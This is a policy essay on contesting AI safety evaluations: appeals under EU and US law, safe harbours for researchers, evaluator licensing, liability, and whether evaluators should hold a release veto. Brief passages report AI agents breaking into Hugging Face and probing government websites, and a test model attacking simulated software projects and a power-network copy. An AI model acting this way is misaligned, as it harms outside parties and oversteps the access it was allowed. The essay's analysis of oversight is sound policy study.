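A developer might also give different versions of a model to its testers and its customers. If a second evaluator then got a different score, nobody could tell whether the first had made a mistake or the model had changed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would take little effort and help anyone who later wanted to challenge a result, but someone would still have to confirm that the developer had attached the identifiers honestly.

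### Second reviews, boards and staff

A second reviewer can dispute the interpretation of an evaluation without running any tests. METR did this with Anthropic's August risk report, whose private version contained estimates that made the public conclusion look less secure. Such a review takes less time than a new evaluation, but METR could write it only because Anthropic had shared the private version, and no one was required to act on what METR wrote.

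A company's directors can overrule its managers, which gives a board committee power that an outside reviewer lacks. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive audit reports without redactions. A committee is also one of the few places where someone could usefully object to a threshold, because the company wrote the threshold and can change it. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to create such committees, but the Accord gives outsiders no right to bring complaints to these committees. The directors also have a legal duty to the company, which may profit from the launch.

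Staff may know about mistakes that no outsider could discover, such as a test run on the wrong model. People who work with AI developers in the EU can report violations anonymously through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect an employee who took the same concern to METR. That omission matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers.

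### A developer's rights in Europe

A developer has its strongest formal rights when a regulator acts on an evaluation. Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights that sellers of other products have under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019).

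Under Article 18, an authority must state the "exact grounds" for a measure and promptly tell the company how to contest it and by when. The company usually has at least ten working days to respond. If the authority acts before the company can respond because the matter is urgent, the measure must be reviewed promptly. Exact grounds are especially valuable in a technical dispute, because a developer that knows only that officials consider its model dangerous cannot tell which test to check.

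When the European Commission is considering a fine, more detailed rules apply under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

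The developer can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally read unredacted documents in the file, but they may not tell the developer what is in them. This could partly solve the mutual privacy problem, since an expert could check an evaluator's test questions without the developer's engineers seeing them. Internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel remain closed, however.

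Developers can also challenge the choice of evaluator. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It may end an appointment if the developer's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not qualify. This high standard makes it hard for a developer to remove an evaluator for being strict, but it could also allow an evaluator with a subtle conflict of interest to stay.

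Two of the Commission's powers make these rights more important. The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests. This protects the test questions, but the developer must then rely on the testers' records to dispute a score. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if a first look at the evidence suggests that the developer has broken the Act.

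Many disputes may never reach a formal decision. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a withdrawal or another measure. The developer can then question a test or offer a fix in private, though the public may never learn what persuaded the officials.

### What the European courts can change

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all the European Commission's decisions under the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). It has the most freedom over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase (European Commission, *Article 101*), so a developer that appeals could pay more.

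The Court's ordinary power over a withdrawal decision is to annul it. Even if the Court thought the withdrawal too harsh, it could not replace it with an order to install a better classifier, and the Commission would have to decide again.

Judges also treat some objections more favourably than others. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic judgments. But it held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. If judges review AI cases in the same way, a developer will have a better chance of proving that a test was faulty than of persuading them that the Commission tolerated too little risk.

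The time a legal challenge takes may matter more than any of this. A challenge does not suspend the Commission's decision unless the Court orders it to. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading laboratory's model releases. A case in the European courts can easily take more than a year, so a developer could win long after it had replaced the model.

### Fighting an American export letter

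Anthropic had far fewer options in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let American courts overturn an agency's arbitrary decisions. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that sends the letters. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

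A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's legal powers. The second argument is hard to win. In 2022 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, asked a federal appeals court to suspend its listing on a trade blacklist. The court refused because the company had not shown that the department had probably violated a clear and mandatory limit on its powers, and an arguable reading of the statute was not enough.

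Under that standard, a developer would have a better chance arguing that using a model is not an export than arguing that officials misjudged a jailbreak. Even the export argument might fail if the judges found the law unclear. A faulty test might hardly matter in an American export case, though in Europe it could be a developer's best ground for appeal.

Members of Congress can also ask the department to explain itself, as four did after the Fable letter. They can embarrass officials or change the law, but their letters do not restore access to a model.

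### Nobody appeals a clearance

A developer has strong reasons to contest a finding that its model is dangerous, but if an evaluator wrongly clears a model, the people at risk usually don't know it. They may also have no official decision to challenge, because the company decided to release the model.

They would also struggle to bring a case in court. An American plaintiff generally has to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to, and a small chance of dying in an engineered epidemic would probably not count. Under the EU's treaties, someone challenging a Commission decision addressed to another party must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, which is rarely possible for a person who faces the same danger as 450 million others.

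The EU's complaints channel for general-purpose models is open only to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on top of a model. They must identify themselves and explain why they qualify. If a complaint leads the Commission to open a case that could end in a fine, it must hear the complainant before closing the case. A firm that sells hospitals a diagnostic tool built on a model could complain about the model's safety tests, but a patient could not. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the scientific panel issue an alert without a complaint and use information it has gathered on its own initiative, but nobody can require the panel to do so.

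If only findings of danger can be appealed, appeals can make evaluation worse even if they correct more mistakes than they cause. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test wrongly flagged 40 safe models as dangerous and wrongly cleared 60 dangerous ones. Suppose developers appeal every finding of danger. They overturn 30 of the 40 false alarms, but their skill and money also let them overturn 14 of the 140 correct findings. Suppose outsiders can also challenge clearances, and they expose 30 of the 60 dangerous models that were cleared but wrongly hold back 38 of the 760 safe ones. As before, B is the loss from withholding a safe model and L is the loss from releasing a dangerous one.

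| Who can appeal | Safe models held back | Dangerous models cleared | Total mistakes | Cost if L = 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 60 | 100 | 580B |
| Developers only | 10 | 74 | 84 | 676B |
| Developers and outsiders | 48 | 44 | 92 | 444B |

Letting only developers appeal produces the fewest mistakes but the most harm. If L is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and B is the harm from withholding a safe one, these appeals do more harm than good whenever 14L is greater than 30B, or when L is more than about 2.1 times B. The success rates behind these figures are invented, and if developers overturned only false alarms, their appeals would do only good. But an evaluator that hears complaints only from developers will also learn to avoid the mistakes that developers complain about.

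### Safe harbours and other remedies

Outsiders who want to contest a clearance need evidence, but to test a model's safeguards they have to send it the kind of request that the developer forbids. The developer could then close their accounts or, in a serious case, sue. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from such consequences if they follow certain rules.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. The condition is necessary because a criminal looking for a jailbreak can also claim to be a researcher. Sensible rules would include reporting a serious flaw to the developer first, staying away from other people's data, and not publishing working instructions for a weapon. The protection should also cover account bans, because a researcher who loses access to the model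 can't finish the test, even if they are safe from a lawsuit.

A safe harbour would be most useful to outsiders testing the safeguards on models that are already public, but it would not give them a helpful-only version, the developer's internal results or an unreleased model. Wider access could follow the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large social media platforms if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and lets the platform propose an alternative. Kalkar and colleagues use these rules as a template for evaluators' access. Legislators could extend the idea to researchers who want to check someone else's clearance, though those researchers would need careful vetting.

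Neither remedy gives the public a right to be heard. In some American states, an official advocate represents consumers when a utility company asks to raise its prices. A similar advocate could read an evaluator's full report in confidence and ask for a second test if the evidence for safety seemed weak. To limit delays, the advocate might have to identify a specific flaw in the report before requesting one.

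The easiest improvement is to have audit findings expire automatically, without anyone having to challenge them. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, if a developer changed its classifiers, the old clearance would expire, and the developer would have to show that the new version was safe.

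### When a test harms someone else

Evaluators can also cause damage directly. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had built the model and was running the test, so there was little doubt about who was responsible once it had identified the attackers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

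The tighter controls and the pause in training that followed were substantial changes, but OpenAI itself decided what would be enough. It did so again in September, when the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

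Responsibility is less clear when an outside evaluator runs the test. UK AISI's exercise with Astra imitated a plausible accident, an internet connection that someone seemed to have left open. The institute had also simulated the outside world, so the model's attacks on software projects harmed nobody. If the connection had been real, the institute would have been responsible for the faulty set-up, but the developer would have supplied a model that would attack strangers. The same question of who is responsible arises for commercial testers such as Irregular, which sets models to work on real software and hardware.

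Before a test begins, the contract between the evaluator and the developer should name the person who will watch the model and can stop it, say who will warn any victims, and divide the cost of any damage. It should also require both sides to keep logs, because victims will need them to find out what the model did. The law may not cover what the contract leaves out. New York's duty to report serious incidents, for example, will apply to large developers but not to the outside firms that test their models.

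### Standards and accreditation for evaluators

Evaluators currently face few formal consequences for mistaken findings, which usually do less visible damage than break-ins. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving a public or nonprofit body the power to grant and withdraw evaluators' licences. Each licence would cover particular kinds of work, so an evaluator qualified to assess AI tutors in schools would not automatically be allowed to test for cyberattacks.

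Each evaluator would write down its question, methods and evidence requirements before starting, and explain any later changes. Its report would separate the planned tests from anything else it tried. This would make it harder to run many tests and report only the most striking results, a weakness that UK AISI researchers who have criticised scheming research would recognise.

Individual testers would take proficiency tests, as forensic scientists do. Some tests would be hidden among ordinary cases so that testers couldn't make a special effort on them. For AI, an examiner might plant a known flaw in a model's safeguards and see whether the evaluator found it. This would also help show how sensitive the evaluation is, which nobody knows for most evaluations, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

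The licensing body would inspect some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. One that made serious or repeated mistakes would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of public companies.

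Self-interest does not explain these proposals very well. Several of the people behind them work for evaluators, which could gain business from a licensing system but would also face inspection and could lose their licences. The larger problem is that the system needs institutions that mostly don't exist and test methods that nobody has validated. Kalkar and colleagues accept this and want the requirements phased in. Some American states have started work on licensing. California will license evaluators that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but will not require developers to use them. A bill in Ohio would let the state withdraw a licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

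### Should evaluators be liable for mistakes?

Courts have had to decide when accountants are liable to third parties who rely on their work. In 1924 the firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent. Ultramares lent the importer money, relying on those accounts, and lost it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the lender could sue the accountants for fraud but not for mere negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

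The fear is even more reasonable for AI. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for a test, and a model it wrongly clears could cause $1 billion in damage. If the evaluator had to pay for all the damage, even a 0.1 per cent chance of such an error would have an expected cost of $1 million, its entire fee. Small evaluators would leave the field, and the rest would refuse to declare any model safe.

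The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This would protect an evaluator that carelessly ran the wrong test as well as a careful one that was unlucky. A better rule would protect evaluators only if they followed their written plan, disclosed what they could not test and kept their records. They would still be liable for gross carelessness, perhaps up to a multiple of their fee. The developer, which earns far more from the model, should still be liable for the harm it causes.

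Developers might also use a clearance to defend themselves against lawsuits. Connecticut's pilot programme lets companies whose systems pass an evaluation use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. If evaluators were immune from liability, someone harmed by a wrongly cleared system could face a favourable report in court and have no claim against the people who wrote it.

### Rotation and published errors

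An evaluator that works with the same developer for years may become too friendly to notice its faults. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating assignments among qualified evaluators or awarding them by competition. Developers could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick the replacement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

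The drawback of rotation is that newcomers need time to learn how a company works. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's data, and a new team would have to repeat much of that effort. Under American law on company accounts, the partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. AI evaluators could adopt the same compromise by rotating their team leaders, though two years might be a better limit than five because models change so quickly.

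Readers also need to know how often an evaluator has been wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing trends in evaluators' performance only in anonymous, combined form. That would help improve methods, but a minister could not use it to choose between two evaluators. A public record for each evaluator would be more useful if it listed corrected scores, conclusions that later evidence contradicted, and challenges that failed.

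A simple count of an evaluator's known errors would be misleading. Suppose an evaluator wrongly fails ten models and wrongly passes ten others. If developers expose eight of the mistaken failures and outsiders discover one of the mistaken passes, the evaluator will appear to be too strict eight times as often as it is too lenient. It could improve its record just by passing more models. The record should therefore include the results of random rechecks of models that passed, since those would find some of the mistakes that nobody had a reason to report.

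## Should evaluators be able to block a release?

No evaluator can block the release of a frontier model today. Several people have proposed giving that power to someone outside the developer, but they disagree about who should have it, and few would give it to evaluators.

### The main proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system called release gate regulation. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests, and independent bodies would later run tests as well. In time, regulators would use the independent results to decide whether to authorise the release of a high-risk model. After a poor result, the regulator would often send the model back for further tests, stronger safeguards or extra training.

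In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei took a similar view and compared frontier models to aircraft. He wants a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter" a model that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

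The detailed version is more cautious. In its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a range of options. Under one, called "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It could act only if one of four things had happened:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result
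- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Read literally, these remedies would apply to a dangerous model only after its launch, and the ban would block only the developer's later models. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter system, since an aircraft needs approval before it carries passengers.

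OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator cannot block deployment under that plan, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The frontier-auditing proposal of January 2026 doesn't give auditors a veto either. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors, with governments setting minimum standards for them and punishing negligent work. They prefer this partly because it keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Kalkar and colleagues are more explicit, calling evaluators' findings "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to use in their own decisions.

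David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, opposes compulsory approval. While the White House was drafting its order on model testing, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models should reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted by Encode AI). Sacks reportedly accepted a voluntary scheme at first, then told Trump that even this might turn into a licensing system (Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026, citing Politico). After Trump signed a voluntary version in June, Sacks warned that America could lose the race with China if it created an "FDA for AI". He said America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He approved of the order's 30-day review, which an earlier draft had set at 90 days, and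 called the change "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*).

### An argument in five premises

A binding veto for evaluators would go further than any of these proposals. The best argument for one has five premises:

1. Some releases risk grave harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to accept that risk.
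3. Independent evaluators can judge the risk better.
4. Legitimate rules can settle in advance how much risk is acceptable, so that evaluators only have to apply them.
5. Weaker measures do not prevent enough of the harm.

Someone other than the developer should be able to veto a release if releases can do grave harm, developers have a conflict of interest, and weaker measures fail. The veto holder need not be an evaluator. Giving evaluators the veto is justified only if they also have better judgement and the rules are written beforehand.

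### Grave harm and the cost of waiting

A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital endangers patients who have never used it. Societies have often waited for a disaster before acting on risks of this kind. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States began requiring approval for new drugs only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

But delay can also harm people who haven't consented to it. If a model could find the flaws in the hospital's software or speed up work on a drug, withholding it would harm patients. Amodei worries about delay in medicine, where he says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process. Sacks doubts the danger and sees "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, although in the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos as at the level of a cyber weapon.

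Blocking a release usually only delays its benefits, while some harms, such as an epidemic, can't be undone. This supports giving evaluators a veto when the possible harm is very large and hard to reverse. It only partly answers the objection to delay, because some patients will die in the meantime. Amodei's four dangers could justify a veto under this standard. Biased answers and bad financial advice would not, and other laws can deal with them.

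### The developer's interest in launching

Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to test less or approve a model early to keep a launch on schedule. A developer could reply that it has a strong reason to be careful, because a disaster would ruin it. OpenAI, for example, reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 without any regulator telling it to.

Much of the damage from a bad release would fall on people other than the developer. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 set back the whole industry, including companies with safer plants. A developer deciding whether to take a similar risk has little reason to consider its rivals' losses, let alone the public's. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator leaves too much of the checking to such a company. Commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, and two crashes killed 346 people.

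But an evaluator with a veto would have its own conflict of interest. The public would blame it for an attack by a model it had cleared, but hardly anyone would notice the benefits lost to a needless delay, so it would be tempted to block releases too often.

### Would following the evaluator lead to better decisions?

An evaluator passes Raz's test if people would act better by treating its "no" as final than by deciding for themselves. It can pass without being better than the developer at detecting danger.

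In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the evaluator's test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 95 per cent of the safe ones. Suppose the developer's own tests catch 90 per cent and clear 98 per cent, the developer acts on the results, and its mistakes are independent of the evaluator's.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
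|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 20 | 16 |
| The developer or the evaluator | 6 | 55 |

The veto stops 14 more dangerous models and holds back 39 more safe ones. If L is again the loss from releasing a dangerous model and B the loss from withholding a safe one, the veto does more good than harm when:

14L > 39B

L > 2.8B

A conscientious developer would not need to be bound by a veto, though. Of the 53 models that pass the developer's tests but fail the evaluator's test, 14 are dangerous, or about 26 per cent. If L = 9B, a developer that counted everyone's losses would withhold any model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so it would withhold these voluntarily once it saw the evaluator's results. A developer that bore all the losses from delay but only a tenth of the harm would have a threshold of about 53 per cent and would release them. In this example, the veto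 improves decisions only because the developer has a conflict of interest.

For a developer, then, the answer to Raz's question is yes when the stakes are high, the developer's interests differ from the public's, and the evaluator can catch dangers the developer misses. The evaluator's access matters a great deal. If a rushed three-day test caught only 20 per cent of dangerous models, the veto would stop four more dangerous models but still hold back 39 more safe ones, which at L = 9B would do more harm than good.

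The veto would also achieve little if the evaluator tended to miss the same dangers as the developer. Kalkar and colleagues report a warning that the small pool of evaluators shares friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with developers' staff, which could create a "monoculture". Adding evaluators from other backgrounds might therefore improve the veto more than adding similar ones.

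A government usually shouldn't let evaluators block a release. If officials count everyone's losses, they can act on the evaluator's findings and gain nothing by binding themselves to obey. They may also know things the evaluator doesn't, such as that criminals already have an equally good tool. Following the evaluator makes more sense if officials can't understand the tests, want a launch for political reasons, or want to punish the developer. A regulator free to overrule its advisers will sometimes do so badly, and the approval of aducanumab may be an example. Even so, a government has much more reason to defer to evaluators about what a model can do than about whether to release it.

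### Writing the value judgement into a rule

An evaluator that has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to block a release is making a moral choice as well as a scientific one. Supporters of a veto could reply that legislators should make that choice beforehand.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to Congress suggests government action only if an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The harm would have to involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. As described, the bill sets a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum probability. An evaluator with a veto would still have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of 50 deaths was enough to block a release.

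Legislators could add a probability threshold and say who has to prove that it has been met. For example, the evaluator might have to block a model unless the developer showed that the chance of such a disaster was below 1 per cent. That would settle the moral question, but nobody can yet measure the probability well enough to apply the rule with confidence. Hassett's phrase "proven safe" includes no number, but no test can prove that a model is safe, so an evaluator who took the phrase literally would have to block every release.

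The rule would also need democratic support. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. Legislators have been more hesitant. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. This premise is the weakest of the five. Lawmakers could write the rule but haven't, and the science is not yet good enough for an evaluator to simply apply it.

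### Whether weaker measures are enough

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* prefers voluntary testing, common standards, quick responses to concrete threats, and early access for people who defend computer systems. It also argues that compulsory approval of a tool that produces speech looks like prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. That objection seems stronger when officials want to control a model's opinions than when they test whether it can hack a bank. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from AEI, another American think tank, argues that compulsory vetting would add little security and badly damage innovation and competition.

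Measures short of a block would deal with many cases. Early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers find them, and a developer can often still restrict a model after launch. These measures work less well if the developer publishes the weights, or if the damage would occur within hours. Without a power to compel tests, evaluators also need the developer's consent, which UK AISI reportedly did not get for Mythos 5.1.

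The US government has already stopped a model, Claude Fable 5. After the order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country still had no clear answer about who should make such a decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, calls this ad hoc governance, argues for compulsory vetting, and says CAISI's budget is too small to assess models systematically. A law with a published test and a right of appeal could therefore restrain a power that officials already use. This is a good argument for giving a regulator a veto bound by rules, but it does little to show that evaluators should hold that veto.

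### One uncertain finding under four designs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in a week. An evaluator reports that in one of ten attempts the model took control of a copy of a power company's network. Judging from the log, the model may have used a password that the testers left in a file by mistake. Checking this will take three weeks.

The evaluator raises a false alarm if it treats the result as a sign of danger when the password explains the result and the model is safe. It misses a danger if it clears the model because it decides that the password explains the result, when the model could have succeeded without the password.

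| Design | False alarm | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | The developer probably launches on time, with some bad publicity | The developer launches, but outside experts can read the report and dispute the evaluator's explanation |
| Licensed private verifiers, one of which must clear the model | The developer goes to a second verifier and loses days or weeks | The developer launches with a certificate that reassures customers |
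| Public regulator advised by evaluators | The regulator can delay the launch or allow a limited one, and the developer can appeal | The regulator can still refuse if it has other evidence, or withdraw the model later |
| Veto held by the evaluator | The developer waits until the evaluator is satisfied, whatever the delay costs | The developer launches, and nobody else has the job of checking again |

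Publishing an evaluator's findings does little harm if they are wrong, but it may not stop the release of a dangerous model if they are right. A developer convinced that the password explained all the findings could still launch on schedule.

The private system has a different weakness, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose there are three verifiers, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of catching a dangerous model. If the developer can try all of them and needs only one clearance, the system stops the model only when all three catch the danger:

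0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Kalkar and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could go to another rating agency if the first refused them a top rating. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. If the developer had to accept the assigned evaluator's answer, the chance of stopping the model would return to 70 per cent.

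A public regulator has the most options. For example, it could let only power companies and other defenders use the model while the testers checked the password. But it would need enough skilled staff to understand the finding within a week.

Sacks's warning about delay applies to both this design and the evaluator's veto. A three-week wait is about a tenth of a lead of six to nine months, but America would lose that much only if research stopped too. A developer can keep training its next model during the wait. Testers would also have fewer uncertain findings in the final week if developers gave them access earlier. Sacks's approval of the 30-day review suggests that a planned check need not slow anyone down.

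An evaluator with a veto could stop a release quickly, and politicians would find it harder to interfere. But the same organisation would run the test, decide in practice how much doubt was acceptable, and judge the developer's first objections. Developers would probably also become more guarded with it. METR's studies of internal systems have relied on companies' cooperation, and employees may speak less freely to an evaluator who can block their release.

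Evaluators could make better use of their knowledge by imposing a short hold, which would end automatically unless a regulator confirmed it. Anthropic suggests something similar for a government agency, whose emergency measures would lapse after a set period if a court did not uphold them. In the example, a three-week hold would give the testers time to check the password, and a false alarm would delay the release by three weeks at most. The hold would not help if the evaluator missed the danger, so the regulator would still need its own power to refuse or withdraw the model. Evaluators would decide only whether a finding was serious enough to check, which they are well placed to judge.

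### Concentrated power and new competitors

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that an agency with the power to approve AI models would probably punish companies the government dislikes. The Fable order makes this fear reasonable, even though nobody has proved a political motive. Amodei shares some of the concern and wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic suggests in its framework that the agency might have to ask a court to act instead of giving orders itself, and that it should hold equally capable models to the same standard.

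Limiting an agency's discretion could also prevent it from acting on a danger that its own experts had found but both the evaluator and the developer had missed. The agency would then lose its main advantage over an evaluator with a veto.

Giving evaluators the veto would transfer power without distributing it much more widely. METR is a small nonprofit, and no voter chose its staff. A law could guard against arbitrary vetoes by requiring two evaluators to agree before blocking a model, but they would then miss many more dangerous models. If each evaluator wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe models and caught 70 per cent of dangerous ones, and their errors were independent, requiring agreement would reduce the share of safe models blocked to 0.25 per cent and the share of dangerous models blocked to 49 per cent.

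The other common worry is that compulsory tests protect established companies from competition. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups, because it covers only developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train and which either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Belfield argues that for companies able to afford such training, compliance would cost little compared with the training itself. He assumed in 2024 that they would train a frontier model only once or twice a year. Leading developers now release models about every two months, so the burden would be heavier than he expected, though still modest for companies of this size.

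A company that had just grown past these limits would have more reason to complain. It would need an evaluator when few were available and some already had partners. Anthropic, for example, already has METR's researchers working in its offices. If evaluators served their existing partners first, the newcomer could wait months for permission to release its model. The law could reduce the existing partners' advantage by setting a deadline for each evaluation and having a public body decide the order.

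Exempting small companies is also risky, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on what a model can do. Small developers with dangerous models would then also need clearance, and they would have the least money to sustain them through a long wait.
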